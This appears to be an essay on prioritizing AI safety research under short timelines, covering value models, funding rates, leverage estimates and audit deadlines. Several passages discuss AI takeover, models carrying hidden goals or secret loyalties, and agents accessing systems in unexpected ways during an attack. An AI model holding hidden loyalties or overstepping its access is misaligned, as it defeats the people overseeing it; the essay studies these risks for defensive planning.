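Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra year of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

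In the second model, work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially and a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The value of early-AI work relative to late-AI work is then the same ratio of probabilities, 0.22, multiplied by the ratio of past work on late AI to past work on early AI, which had a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.66, so in this model late-AI work is worth about one and a half times as much as early-AI work.

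The models differ because a large future workforce makes early work on late AI nearly worthless in the first model but doesn't reduce its value in the second. Suppose people have done 20 researcher-years of work on late AI so far and will have done 1,000 by the time it arrives. In the first model, one extra researcher-year now raises the final total to 1,001, an increase of 0.1%. In the second, it raises today's total by 5%, and that 5% persists, so the final total is 1,050, including 49 further researcher-years that the extra one brought in.

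Both assumptions are extreme. Cotton-Barratt chose them so that the models would err in opposite directions, and he expected the truth to lie in between. The estimates also varied widely. Combining the lowest gives 0.12 in the first model and 0.17 in the second, and combining the highest gives 153 and 17. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so a very good opportunity in one is often better than a typical one in the other.

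### Running the models with today's odds

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late AI much more likely than early AI. That is no longer true. The next table keeps his other median estimates and changes only the probability of early AI, now defined as AI within about five years. It assumes that AI comes late if it does not come early. The 20% figure is Ord's from March, and 50% is close to Greenblatt's.

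| Chance of early AI | Early-to-late ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (2015 median) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 3 |

With these inputs, early-AI work is worth more in the first model if the chance of early AI is above about 6%, and in the second if it is above 25%. Anyone who accepts the short forecasts would therefore favor it in both models. Someone with Ord's odds would favor it only in the first, a split much like the one the researchers got in 2015.

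This is only an illustration, because the other inputs were guesses made for a 20-year cutoff. The ratio of past work is probably the most out of date, since a larger share of safety researchers now study existing models and much of what they learn is relevant to early AI. If past work were split evenly between early and late AI, the second model would give 0.25 at a 20% chance and 1 at a 50% chance, and early-AI work would lose its advantage. A shorter cutoff favors early-AI work in the first model. There is less time to work on AI that arrives within five years than within 20, so the ratio of total work could be well above 10.

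The two kinds of work also overlap. A method for auditing today's models may help with later ones, and people who build it for early AI may go on to work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt's second model treats the two kinds of work as independent. He called this assumption unrealistic but did not know which way it skewed the result.

The assumption of logarithmic returns may be the models' biggest problem when applied to new subfields. Suppose a subfield needs 100 researcher-years of work before anybody can use its results, but there is only time for 40 if AI comes early. Another year of work would achieve nothing in that case, yet the models would assign it a high value because so little work has been done. The models suit subfields where partial results are useful, but they overrate early work in subfields that must complete many stages before producing anything useful.

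Cotton-Barratt also argued that people will do too little to prepare for early AI because they hate to look silly. Preparing for an event with a 1% chance will look foolish afterward in 99 cases out of 100. This argument was stronger in 2015, when few people expected AI soon, than it is now that leading forecasters do.

### Spending money now or saving it

Funders face a similar choice, but they can save money more easily than researchers can save time. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled this choice in 2022. In their model, a single funder spends some of its money each year on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of success barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. A computer program looks for the spending plan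 that gives the best overall chance of success, given the user's timelines.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. If safety is hard and the median date for AI is 2030, the best annual spending rate this decade is about 35%. If the median is instead 2050, the rate falls below 10%, because the funder has time to save up to get through the steep part of the curve. If safety is easy, the rate varies less, from about 25% to 15%.

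They guessed that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's research output by only 23%. On that assumption, a budget spread evenly over ten years buys about three times as much research as the same budget spread over two, and five times as much as the same budget spent in one. Even rich funders therefore can't easily make up for a late start by spending more. Influence also declines with time. In their model, it loses half its value in less than three years, as new developers overtake the ones that safety researchers know.

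The economist Philip Trammell raised the main objection, which is that the model assumes one funder controls all the money, while real funders react to one another. If a foundation announces that it will pay for AI welfare research this year, another may save its money for later, and total spending hardly changes. Trammell thought that a funder with only part of the budget should treat the problem as a game among funders, which is much harder to solve. The modelers replied that the funders shared a goal closely enough to count as one. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, when governments and AI companies pay for large safety teams, but it may still hold for the smallest subfields, which have few funders.

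Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable, and users have to guess the model's roughly 40 inputs. One of Cook and Corlouer's own inputs was soon wrong. In October 2022, they estimated that the wider effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, had $32.3 billion available. That included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the next month. The bankruptcy also shows that funders may not have the money they plan to spend later.

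### Which timelines give the most leverage

The value of early work also depends on what happens after AI arrives. In Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare leverage under three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leverage here means the expected effect of a given effort if a particular timeline is correct.

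The expected value of the future can be modeled as P × V, where P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the value of the future if takeover is avoided, on a scale from 0 (a future after takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Work can raise either number. If P is 80% and V is 0.5, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.005, and raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008. Preventing takeover is therefore worth more when the future without a takeover would go well, and improving that future is worth more when takeover is unlikely.

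Taylor estimated V at 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, while MacAskill estimated it at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's estimates are about three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but both put 2035 highest. They think a few people are more likely to seize power in the 2027 case, and that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence in the 2045 case.

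By these figures, preventing takeover in 2035 is worth 29 to 54% more than preventing it in 2027. So someone has more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk then by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points as in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill think this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. They doubt it is for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. They conclude that direct work against takeover has the most leverage near the short end of a two-to-ten-year range, and funding near the long end.

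For work that improves futures without a takeover, they favor timelines of more than ten years. They expect P to be higher on those timelines because safety researchers will have had longer to prepare and AI will probably improve more gradually once it automates research. They could not tell whether there would be more or less room to raise V, so they based their preference on the higher P.

The value of planning for a timeline depends on its leverage multiplied by its probability. If work on V had twice as much leverage in 2045 as in 2027, someone who thought 2027 three times as likely should still plan for 2027. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes. Taylor and MacAskill write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead of 2035.

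### Should coup researchers plan for long timelines?

Forethought's note counts preventing AI-enabled coups as improving the future, so its general advice implies that coup research has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. However, the estimates in its appendix suggest that coup research has more leverage if AI comes sooner.

Taylor guessed how likely the United States was to gain a decisive lead over its rivals, and how likely a coup was if it did. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk of an American coup, assuming no AI takeover. Taylor also estimated the value of a future that avoids such a coup.

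| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US gains a decisive lead | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup if it does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Overall risk of a US coup | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Value of the future without extreme concentration of power | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Gain from removing a tenth of the coup risk (2027 = 1) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

If researchers could remove the same share of the risk on any timeline, they would achieve almost three times as much on a 2027 timeline as on a 2035 one, and ten times as much as on a 2045 one. A higher chance of avoiding takeover on the 2035 timeline could reverse this only if it were at least 2.7 times the chance on the 2027 timeline. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the chance on the 2027 timeline would have to be below about 37%.

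This calculation's weakest assumption is that a subfield removes the same share of the risk however long it has to mature. A subfield with one year left might remove a thirtieth of the risk, while one with nine years could remove a tenth, and then 2035 would come out slightly ahead. Forethought's note observes that researchers have analyzed coups in depth only in the last few years and may find much better safeguards with another decade. But it also argues that safety researchers have more influence over AI companies now than they will later, especially if governments or Chinese companies take the lead. Coup safeguards depend on that influence more than most research does, because insiders have to accept limits on their own power.

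Taylor and MacAskill point out that there is less takeover risk to remove on longer timelines, which limits how much anyone can achieve. The same limit should apply to coups.

Their division into two kinds of work also doesn't fit some of the new subfields neatly, and they acknowledge that this is true of many strategies. An audit that finds a hidden purpose in a model helps against coups if a person planted the purpose, and against takeover if it arose in training. The case for working on such audits under short timelines therefore doesn't depend on how we classify coups.

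The advice to plan for long timelines fits gradual disempowerment better. If AI went from automating research to surpassing people within months, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have little time to happen. Research on this loss is also slow in any case.

It is harder to say whether work on AI welfare is worth more on short timelines. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum version of the note, explicitly assumes that nobody can change the value of a future after AI takeover. Someone who thinks AI systems might suffer could reject that assumption, because it would matter a great deal whether the systems that took over had good lives. Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI companies to take unusual concerns such as digital sentience more seriously on short timelines, while safety researchers still have close ties to the companies. Anthropic's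 welfare policies fit that expectation.

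## What early work is worth doing if only a few years remain?

Research makes a difference when somebody uses it, which can be years after publication. If time is short, researchers can start by asking who might first act on a result, what that person would need, and when. Some work in the new subfields could be useful within a year, some within about three years, and some only later.

One result in multi-agent safety is almost ready to use. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents built safer software when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety specification. A company that sells tools for running teams of agents could repeat the test on its newest model within weeks and make this arrangement the default. If it didn't help, the company could change the default back.

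Audits for secret loyalties will probably take two or three years to develop. Researchers can already plant a hidden goal in a test model and ask auditors to find it. Researchers would still have to show that auditors can find a loyalty that a skilled insider has tried to conceal, and would need access to the weights and training data of real models. They would also have to persuade a company's leaders to let outsiders check whether its models are secretly loyal to those leaders, which may take longer than the technical work.

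Gradual disempowerment researchers face the longest wait, because no government yet lives on taxes from AI profits.

Asking a narrower question can sometimes produce useful results sooner. Researchers may not know for decades whether language models are conscious, but a list of precautions that have little downside if they aren't could help a company next month.

The essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, revised in March 2026, is pessimistic about most of this work. Post-alignment problems are the dangers that would remain even if researchers solved alignment, including AI welfare, gradual disempowerment and misuse. The author expects no meaningful progress on them in ten years, because philosophers have made barely any progress on comparable problems in 300. There are also many such problems, and failure on any one could be catastrophic. If researchers had an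 even chance of solving each of eight independent problems in time, they would have a 0.4% chance of solving all eight.

Short timelines are a good reason not to count on complete solutions, but a weaker reason to stop research. A safeguard that prevents one coup in ten is worth having even if nobody solves the wider problem of concentrated power.

The author prefers work that helps with every problem at once, such as preparing for a pause in AI development. Another option is to build AI of roughly human ability and use it on these problems before building anything stronger. The author doubts this would work, because AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, where answers are hard to grade. One reader replied that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to too. That may be true, but the solutions could still come too late if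 AI has already set off an intelligence explosion.

### Handing an unfinished agenda to AI

If AI is going to do much of the research, people can still prepare research agendas for it. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even hopelessly incomplete agendas are useful for this. People will be able to point AI toward a line of work only if somebody has already described it. The better they understand the work, the better they can direct the AI and judge whether the work is a good use of its time. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment.

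The argument holds even if there is no real chance that AI will take a long time to arrive. Nesov applied it mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, which might have no practical use for decades if people had to do all the work. It mattered less for interpretability and control, which had nearer-term uses. Among the new subfields, it matters most for AI welfare and gradual disempowerment.

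A human-written research agenda helps if AI can carry out the research before it can write such an agenda itself, but the two abilities might arrive together. Epoch AI's tests suggest that current models are better at carrying out research than at choosing it. While that remains true, a good agenda gives the models direction they can't yet provide themselves. If their judgment catches up within a few months, the agenda will be useful only for those months.

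In AI welfare research, another reason to write the agenda early is that an AI studying the subject would be investigating the moral status of systems like itself. People would have better grounds to trust its answer if they had written down in advance what evidence would count.

A wrong agenda could also do damage. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, worried that flawed work on agent foundations would entrench bad ideas, and suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and ways to verify results. The risk depends on how quickly somebody would notice the mistake. Suppose a good agenda saves an AI research group six months and a bad one wastes six. Handing over an agenda is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be good than bad. If it includes a test that would expose a bad idea within one month, the chance that it is good only needs to be above one in seven.

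Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because researchers who have spent years on theory would like to believe Nesov's argument that short timelines don't make it useless. Another reader called the argument "cope". It could still be right, but the motive is a reason to look at what researchers do after accepting it. Those who really expect AI to finish the work should spend less time on new theorems and more on explaining the problem, recording failures and designing checks. A researcher who changes nothing may have accepted the argument because it was comforting.

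Researchers could test the argument directly by giving one set of AI agents a detailed agenda on, say, measuring human influence over a government, and another set only a one-sentence statement of the problem. Experts who didn't know which agents had the agenda would then grade the results. Researchers could also include an agenda with a deliberate mistake and see how many agents noticed it. The experiment would take weeks, and they could repeat it with each new generation of models to see whether human agendas still improved the results.

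Even if Nesov is right, the people doing long-term research could instead be testing existing systems or helping with policy. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that long-term research is about a tenth as useful if timelines are short as it is if they are long. David Manheim agreed with Nesov, partly for a different reason. He thought an early form of general AI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, which would leave more time to use the research than a short forecast suggests.

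### What an agenda needs before AI can use it

Early work needs to produce more than a list of interesting questions. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one reader concluded that the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could ultimately work. That favors doing the hardest part first, so if an agenda depends on one doubtful assumption, people should examine it before they develop the rest.

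For AI welfare, a useful handover might contain the following:

- Definitions, with a few example systems that rival camps agree to assess.
- The decision that the research should inform, such as whether a company may delete a retired model.
- Experiments whose possible results would favor one explanation over another. For example, researchers want to know whether a "pain direction" in a model merely reflects human writing about pain.
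- Approaches that failed, with enough detail that an AI doesn't repeat them.
- Results that should make people abandon the agenda.
- Questions that people mean to answer themselves, such as how much they would sacrifice for a being that has a 5% chance of suffering.

Most new subfields could write such a document in a few months, and writing it would also test whether they have a shared framework.

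Someone also has to run the agenda, and two readers of Nesov's post disagreed about who will be able to. One argued that company leaders will decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda those leaders don't respect won't be pursued. This reader therefore thought that people who want to influence the work should build credibility now, partly so that companies will hire them to supervise AI agents. The other reader thought this gave the leaders too much importance, because no company stays ahead for long, and outsiders can pursue whatever agenda they like as long as one company sells access to a strong model.

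The reply was that companies control the computing power and may keep more of it for themselves once AI is speeding up their research. They might also stop selling their strongest models, for instance if the models became too useful for hacking. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model.

Some subfields need help from AI companies more than others. Philosophers writing about AI welfare could probably manage with a model a few months old. Multi-agent researchers, who already use billions of tokens in a single study, would find it much harder to work without a company's help.

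### Leaving the engineering until later

Some safety researchers give advice that seems to conflict with Nesov's. They recommend postponing projects that need a lot of engineering, because better AI will soon do the engineering for much less. The usual comparison is with space travel. A ship that needs 100 years to reach a star will arrive after one that leaves 20 years later and needs only 50, so the first crew would do better to stay home and work on engines.

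The spaceship comparison is more useful for deciding how to save labor than how to finish early. Suppose AI progress each year halves the time that coding takes. A project that needs six months of coding now would need only three if it started in a year, but it would finish nine months later than if it had started now. Waiting a year leads to an earlier finish only if the coding would otherwise take more than two years. Researchers can also switch to a better AI model partway through a project, whereas a spaceship usually can't change engines after it leaves.

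Delaying a project makes sense when nobody needs the result soon and the researchers have something better to do in the meantime. A simulated economy with thousands of AI agents is a good candidate for delay. Building one now might take a small group a year, and the models inside it would be out of date by the time it was ready. A small test of whether a team of agents sticks to a budget even when that harms patients is worth running now, because companies are already selling teams of agents.

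Starting early also makes sense when a result may be needed in time for a particular decision, or when the evidence may disappear. People learn to recognize a bad experiment by running experiments, so a researcher who leaves all the practical work to future AI may be unable to tell whether that AI has done it properly.

Both pieces of advice recommend much the same work for 2027, which is to define the problem, choose the tests and write instructions that an AI could follow, while leaving large amounts of software for later. They differ on theory that has no foreseeable user. Nesov would continue it so that people can direct AI better, while someone who takes the spaceship comparison seriously would ask why AI couldn't do it with less effort in two years.

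### Work with a date attached

Some decisions have a deadline, which makes it easier to see what would be too late. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. They agreed on dates in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord still does not set a date by which the auditors must finish their work.

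State laws will soon add legal duties for large AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Illinois's law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

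| Date | What developers have promised or must do | What a new subfield could supply |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls | Existing safety-case templates, and METR's published reviews as examples |
| January 1, 2027 | Follow New York's rules on frameworks and incident reports | A way to describe incidents that involve many agents |
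| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | A requirement to test teams of agents, and a list of who can direct the strongest internal models |
| From 2028 | Undergo annual independent audits in Illinois | A tested method for auditing safety cases, and perhaps for finding hidden loyalties |

New research started now can't be finished before the end of December, but after a company hires an auditor, the two still have to agree on what the auditor will examine. Researchers who have something ready in early 2027 could influence that choice. A one-year project that starts now would finish just before the first Illinois audits.

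Safety cases would help the most, because they would let the new auditors dispute a company's claims one by one, as METR did with Anthropic's. The auditors could also publish their disagreements, if their contracts allow it.

Multi-agent researchers can also contribute to the standard. The companies promised controls to ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents did this together. A standard that covers only single agents could miss the next such case. One more sentence would close the gap by requiring companies that run their models in teams to test them in teams. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from one company's models, but the requirement would add little burden.

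Researchers on AI-enabled coups could ask auditors to record who can give orders to a company's most capable internal systems and whether anyone else can see those orders. Auditors need no new science to do this, whereas a test for secret loyalties isn't ready.

Auditors have no measurement of AI welfare or gradual disempowerment that they could apply by January, and the accord's published deadlines don't require one. Pressing for one now would probably do more harm than good. For example, if a rule protected only models that express stable preferences, a developer could avoid it by training its models to deny having any, and researchers would lose one of their few sources of evidence.

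Other immature ideas can cause trouble once they are written into a rule, as NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA showed. Statutes can be even harder to change than an agency's guidelines. Waiting has a drawback too, because a company that must have minimum standards by the end of January will write its own if nobody offers better ones.

A sensible compromise is for rules to specify duties but not measurements. A rule can require a developer to state its argument for safety, show it to a qualified outsider and publish the outsider's objections. The rule doesn't have to say what test score counts as safe. If a rule does need a number, it can include an expiry date. Researchers can also test a rule by writing a detailed, plausible scenario in which it succeeds, as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. *AI 2040* claims that most AI policy proposals fail this test. For a rule on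 AI-enabled coups, the scenario would have to explain why the person planning the coup couldn't fire the auditor.

### Records that nobody can collect afterward

One reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* compared AI safety with research on aging. Human research on aging can still be useful even if AI solves aging, as many people expect, because much of it consists of following slow changes in living people. An AI that arrives in 2030 can analyze blood samples from 2027 far better than we can, but only if someone collected them at the time.

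Gradual disempowerment researchers have the same problem. If they want to show in 2032 that people have lost control of an institution, they will need to know how much control people had before. Some of that evidence will survive without any help. Governments publish how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, for instance, and historians will be able to look it up. Researchers should spend their effort on facts that nobody currently records:

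- How often do officials overrule a recommendation made by software?
- How long could a tax office or hospital keep working if its AI systems were switched off?
- When a citizen appeals a decision, does a person with the power to change it read the appeal?

A small group could ask fifty offices the same questions every year. If it started in January 2027, it would have two sets of answers by January 2028 and four by January 2030. Many offices already use AI, so the record would miss the start of the change, but one begun in 2030 would miss more. Nobody yet knows which of these measures will matter most, which is a reason to collect several cheap ones.

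Other subfields also have evidence to save. AI welfare researchers may later want to repeat an experiment on a 2026 model, which is possible only if its developer has kept the weights and a record of how it was trained. Multi-agent researchers will want logs of early interactions between agents from different companies. Companies may delete these logs to protect customers or save money, so someone has to ask for them early and agree with the companies on how to remove personal details.

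These records become useful late, but people have to start collecting them now. They also fit Nesov's argument well, because an AI might develop a better theory of disempowerment without human help but couldn't recover observations that nobody made.

### Who would do the work

New and older subfields both need experienced people. McAleese counted roughly 100 people working on evaluations. If five of them moved to a new subfield with 20 members, the new subfield would grow by a quarter and the evaluations groups would shrink by a twentieth. That might be a good trade in an ordinary year, but it looks worse in early 2027, when six companies need auditors and new safety teams.

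The accord would give the new subfields more users for their work, but it may also draw away some of the people who could improve that work. If each company added three specialists to its internal team and its auditor added three more, they would need 36 people in total, many with the same skills as those who write and review safety cases. The companies can probably pay more than a research nonprofit.

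Neglect is a reason to move into a new subfield. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that AI companies mostly ignore post-alignment problems, with Anthropic's modest work on AI welfare as a partial exception. One more person therefore makes a larger difference there than in alignment, which the companies already fund. But the companies' lack of interest also makes it less likely that anyone will use the results. A move makes most sense when someone is waiting to use the new subfield's results and the subfield lacks a particular skill. Often a temporary move is enough. For example, an evaluator could spend two weeks helping welfare researchers design a better experiment and then go back to testing models.

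### Proposals to lengthen the window

Another response to a short window is to try to lengthen it. After concluding that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. They would prefer that the whole industry pause first and that governments then make an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous.

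In July, the AI Futures Project had already described the agreement it wanted in a scenario called Plan A. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish their AI research, and dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants transparency about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check the companies' work. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Axios lists obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China.

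By November, that schedule looked slow compared with the group's own forecast. A deal in 2029 would come about two years after the date by which the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher, which helps explain why it wants the industry to pause first.

Other proposals set no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The paper acknowledges that this would give up America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

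Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a looser approach on November 30. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

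Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a week earlier. But perplexity doesn't show whether people can monitor a model, so the first limit would also need another test. Altman and Brockman also don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

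The proposal could still help the new subfield of safety cases, because a company that has to show it has enough safeguards before going further needs something very like a safety case. It would add time only if a company failed to make its case and actually stopped.

### What a longer window would change

Slowing AI research, even without stopping it, could provide a lot more time. The best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is that cutting the computing power for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion take about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, so one that would have taken a year would take about six.

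With ten years, training people would be worthwhile again. A subfield with 20 members that grows by 25% a year would have 39 after three years and 186 after ten. Doctoral students could finish their degrees and supervise others, researchers could compare governments across several elections, and regulators could revise their first rules more than once.

Some research is useful only if a slowdown happens. Larsen would like proposals for a regulator that reasons well, resists capture by industry and is acceptable to those already in power. He admits that his team knows less about designing regulators than about AI. Political scientists who study coups or gradual disempowerment would be well placed to help. A rough design is worth having before any deal, since governments would need the regulator soon after signing.

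A longer window wouldn't postpone every danger. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the Plan A scenario, in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments would then depend much less on most people's labor, years before superintelligence arrived. Researchers studying gradual disempowerment would have more time, but they would still need safeguards well before 2040.

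The extra time might also disappear suddenly. Tom Davidson, whom Larsen cites, objects that Plan A would let computing power accumulate, and that companies could quickly redirect it to AI research if the agreement broke down. If that happened after three years, a subfield that had planned for ten and had no results yet would have little time left to produce any.

The table lists work for three possible windows, counted from December 2026. Anyone unsure how long the window is should start with the one-year column, because all of that work stays useful if the window turns out to be longer.

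| Subfield | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Give new auditors a template and ask them to publish their objections | Test ways to judge a model's character; revise the first standards | Train reviewers for a regulator that can refuse a release |
| AI welfare | Adopt cheap, reversible precautions; save models and training records; write a handover agenda | Repeat the same experiments on base models from several developers | Train researchers and work on theories of consciousness |
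| Multi-agent safety | Test teams as well as single agents; make one agent responsible for safety | Learn which remedies suit which settings; study agents from different companies together | Develop and revise standards for large networks of agents |
| Gradual disempowerment | Start yearly records of human control; choose a few measures | Look for early changes; try out safeguards in a few institutions | Compare countries across several elections and adjust the safeguards |
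| AI-enabled coups | Record who can direct the strongest internal models; let someone independent see the orders | Develop audits for secret loyalties and negotiate deep access | Build legal and military safeguards that insiders can't switch off |
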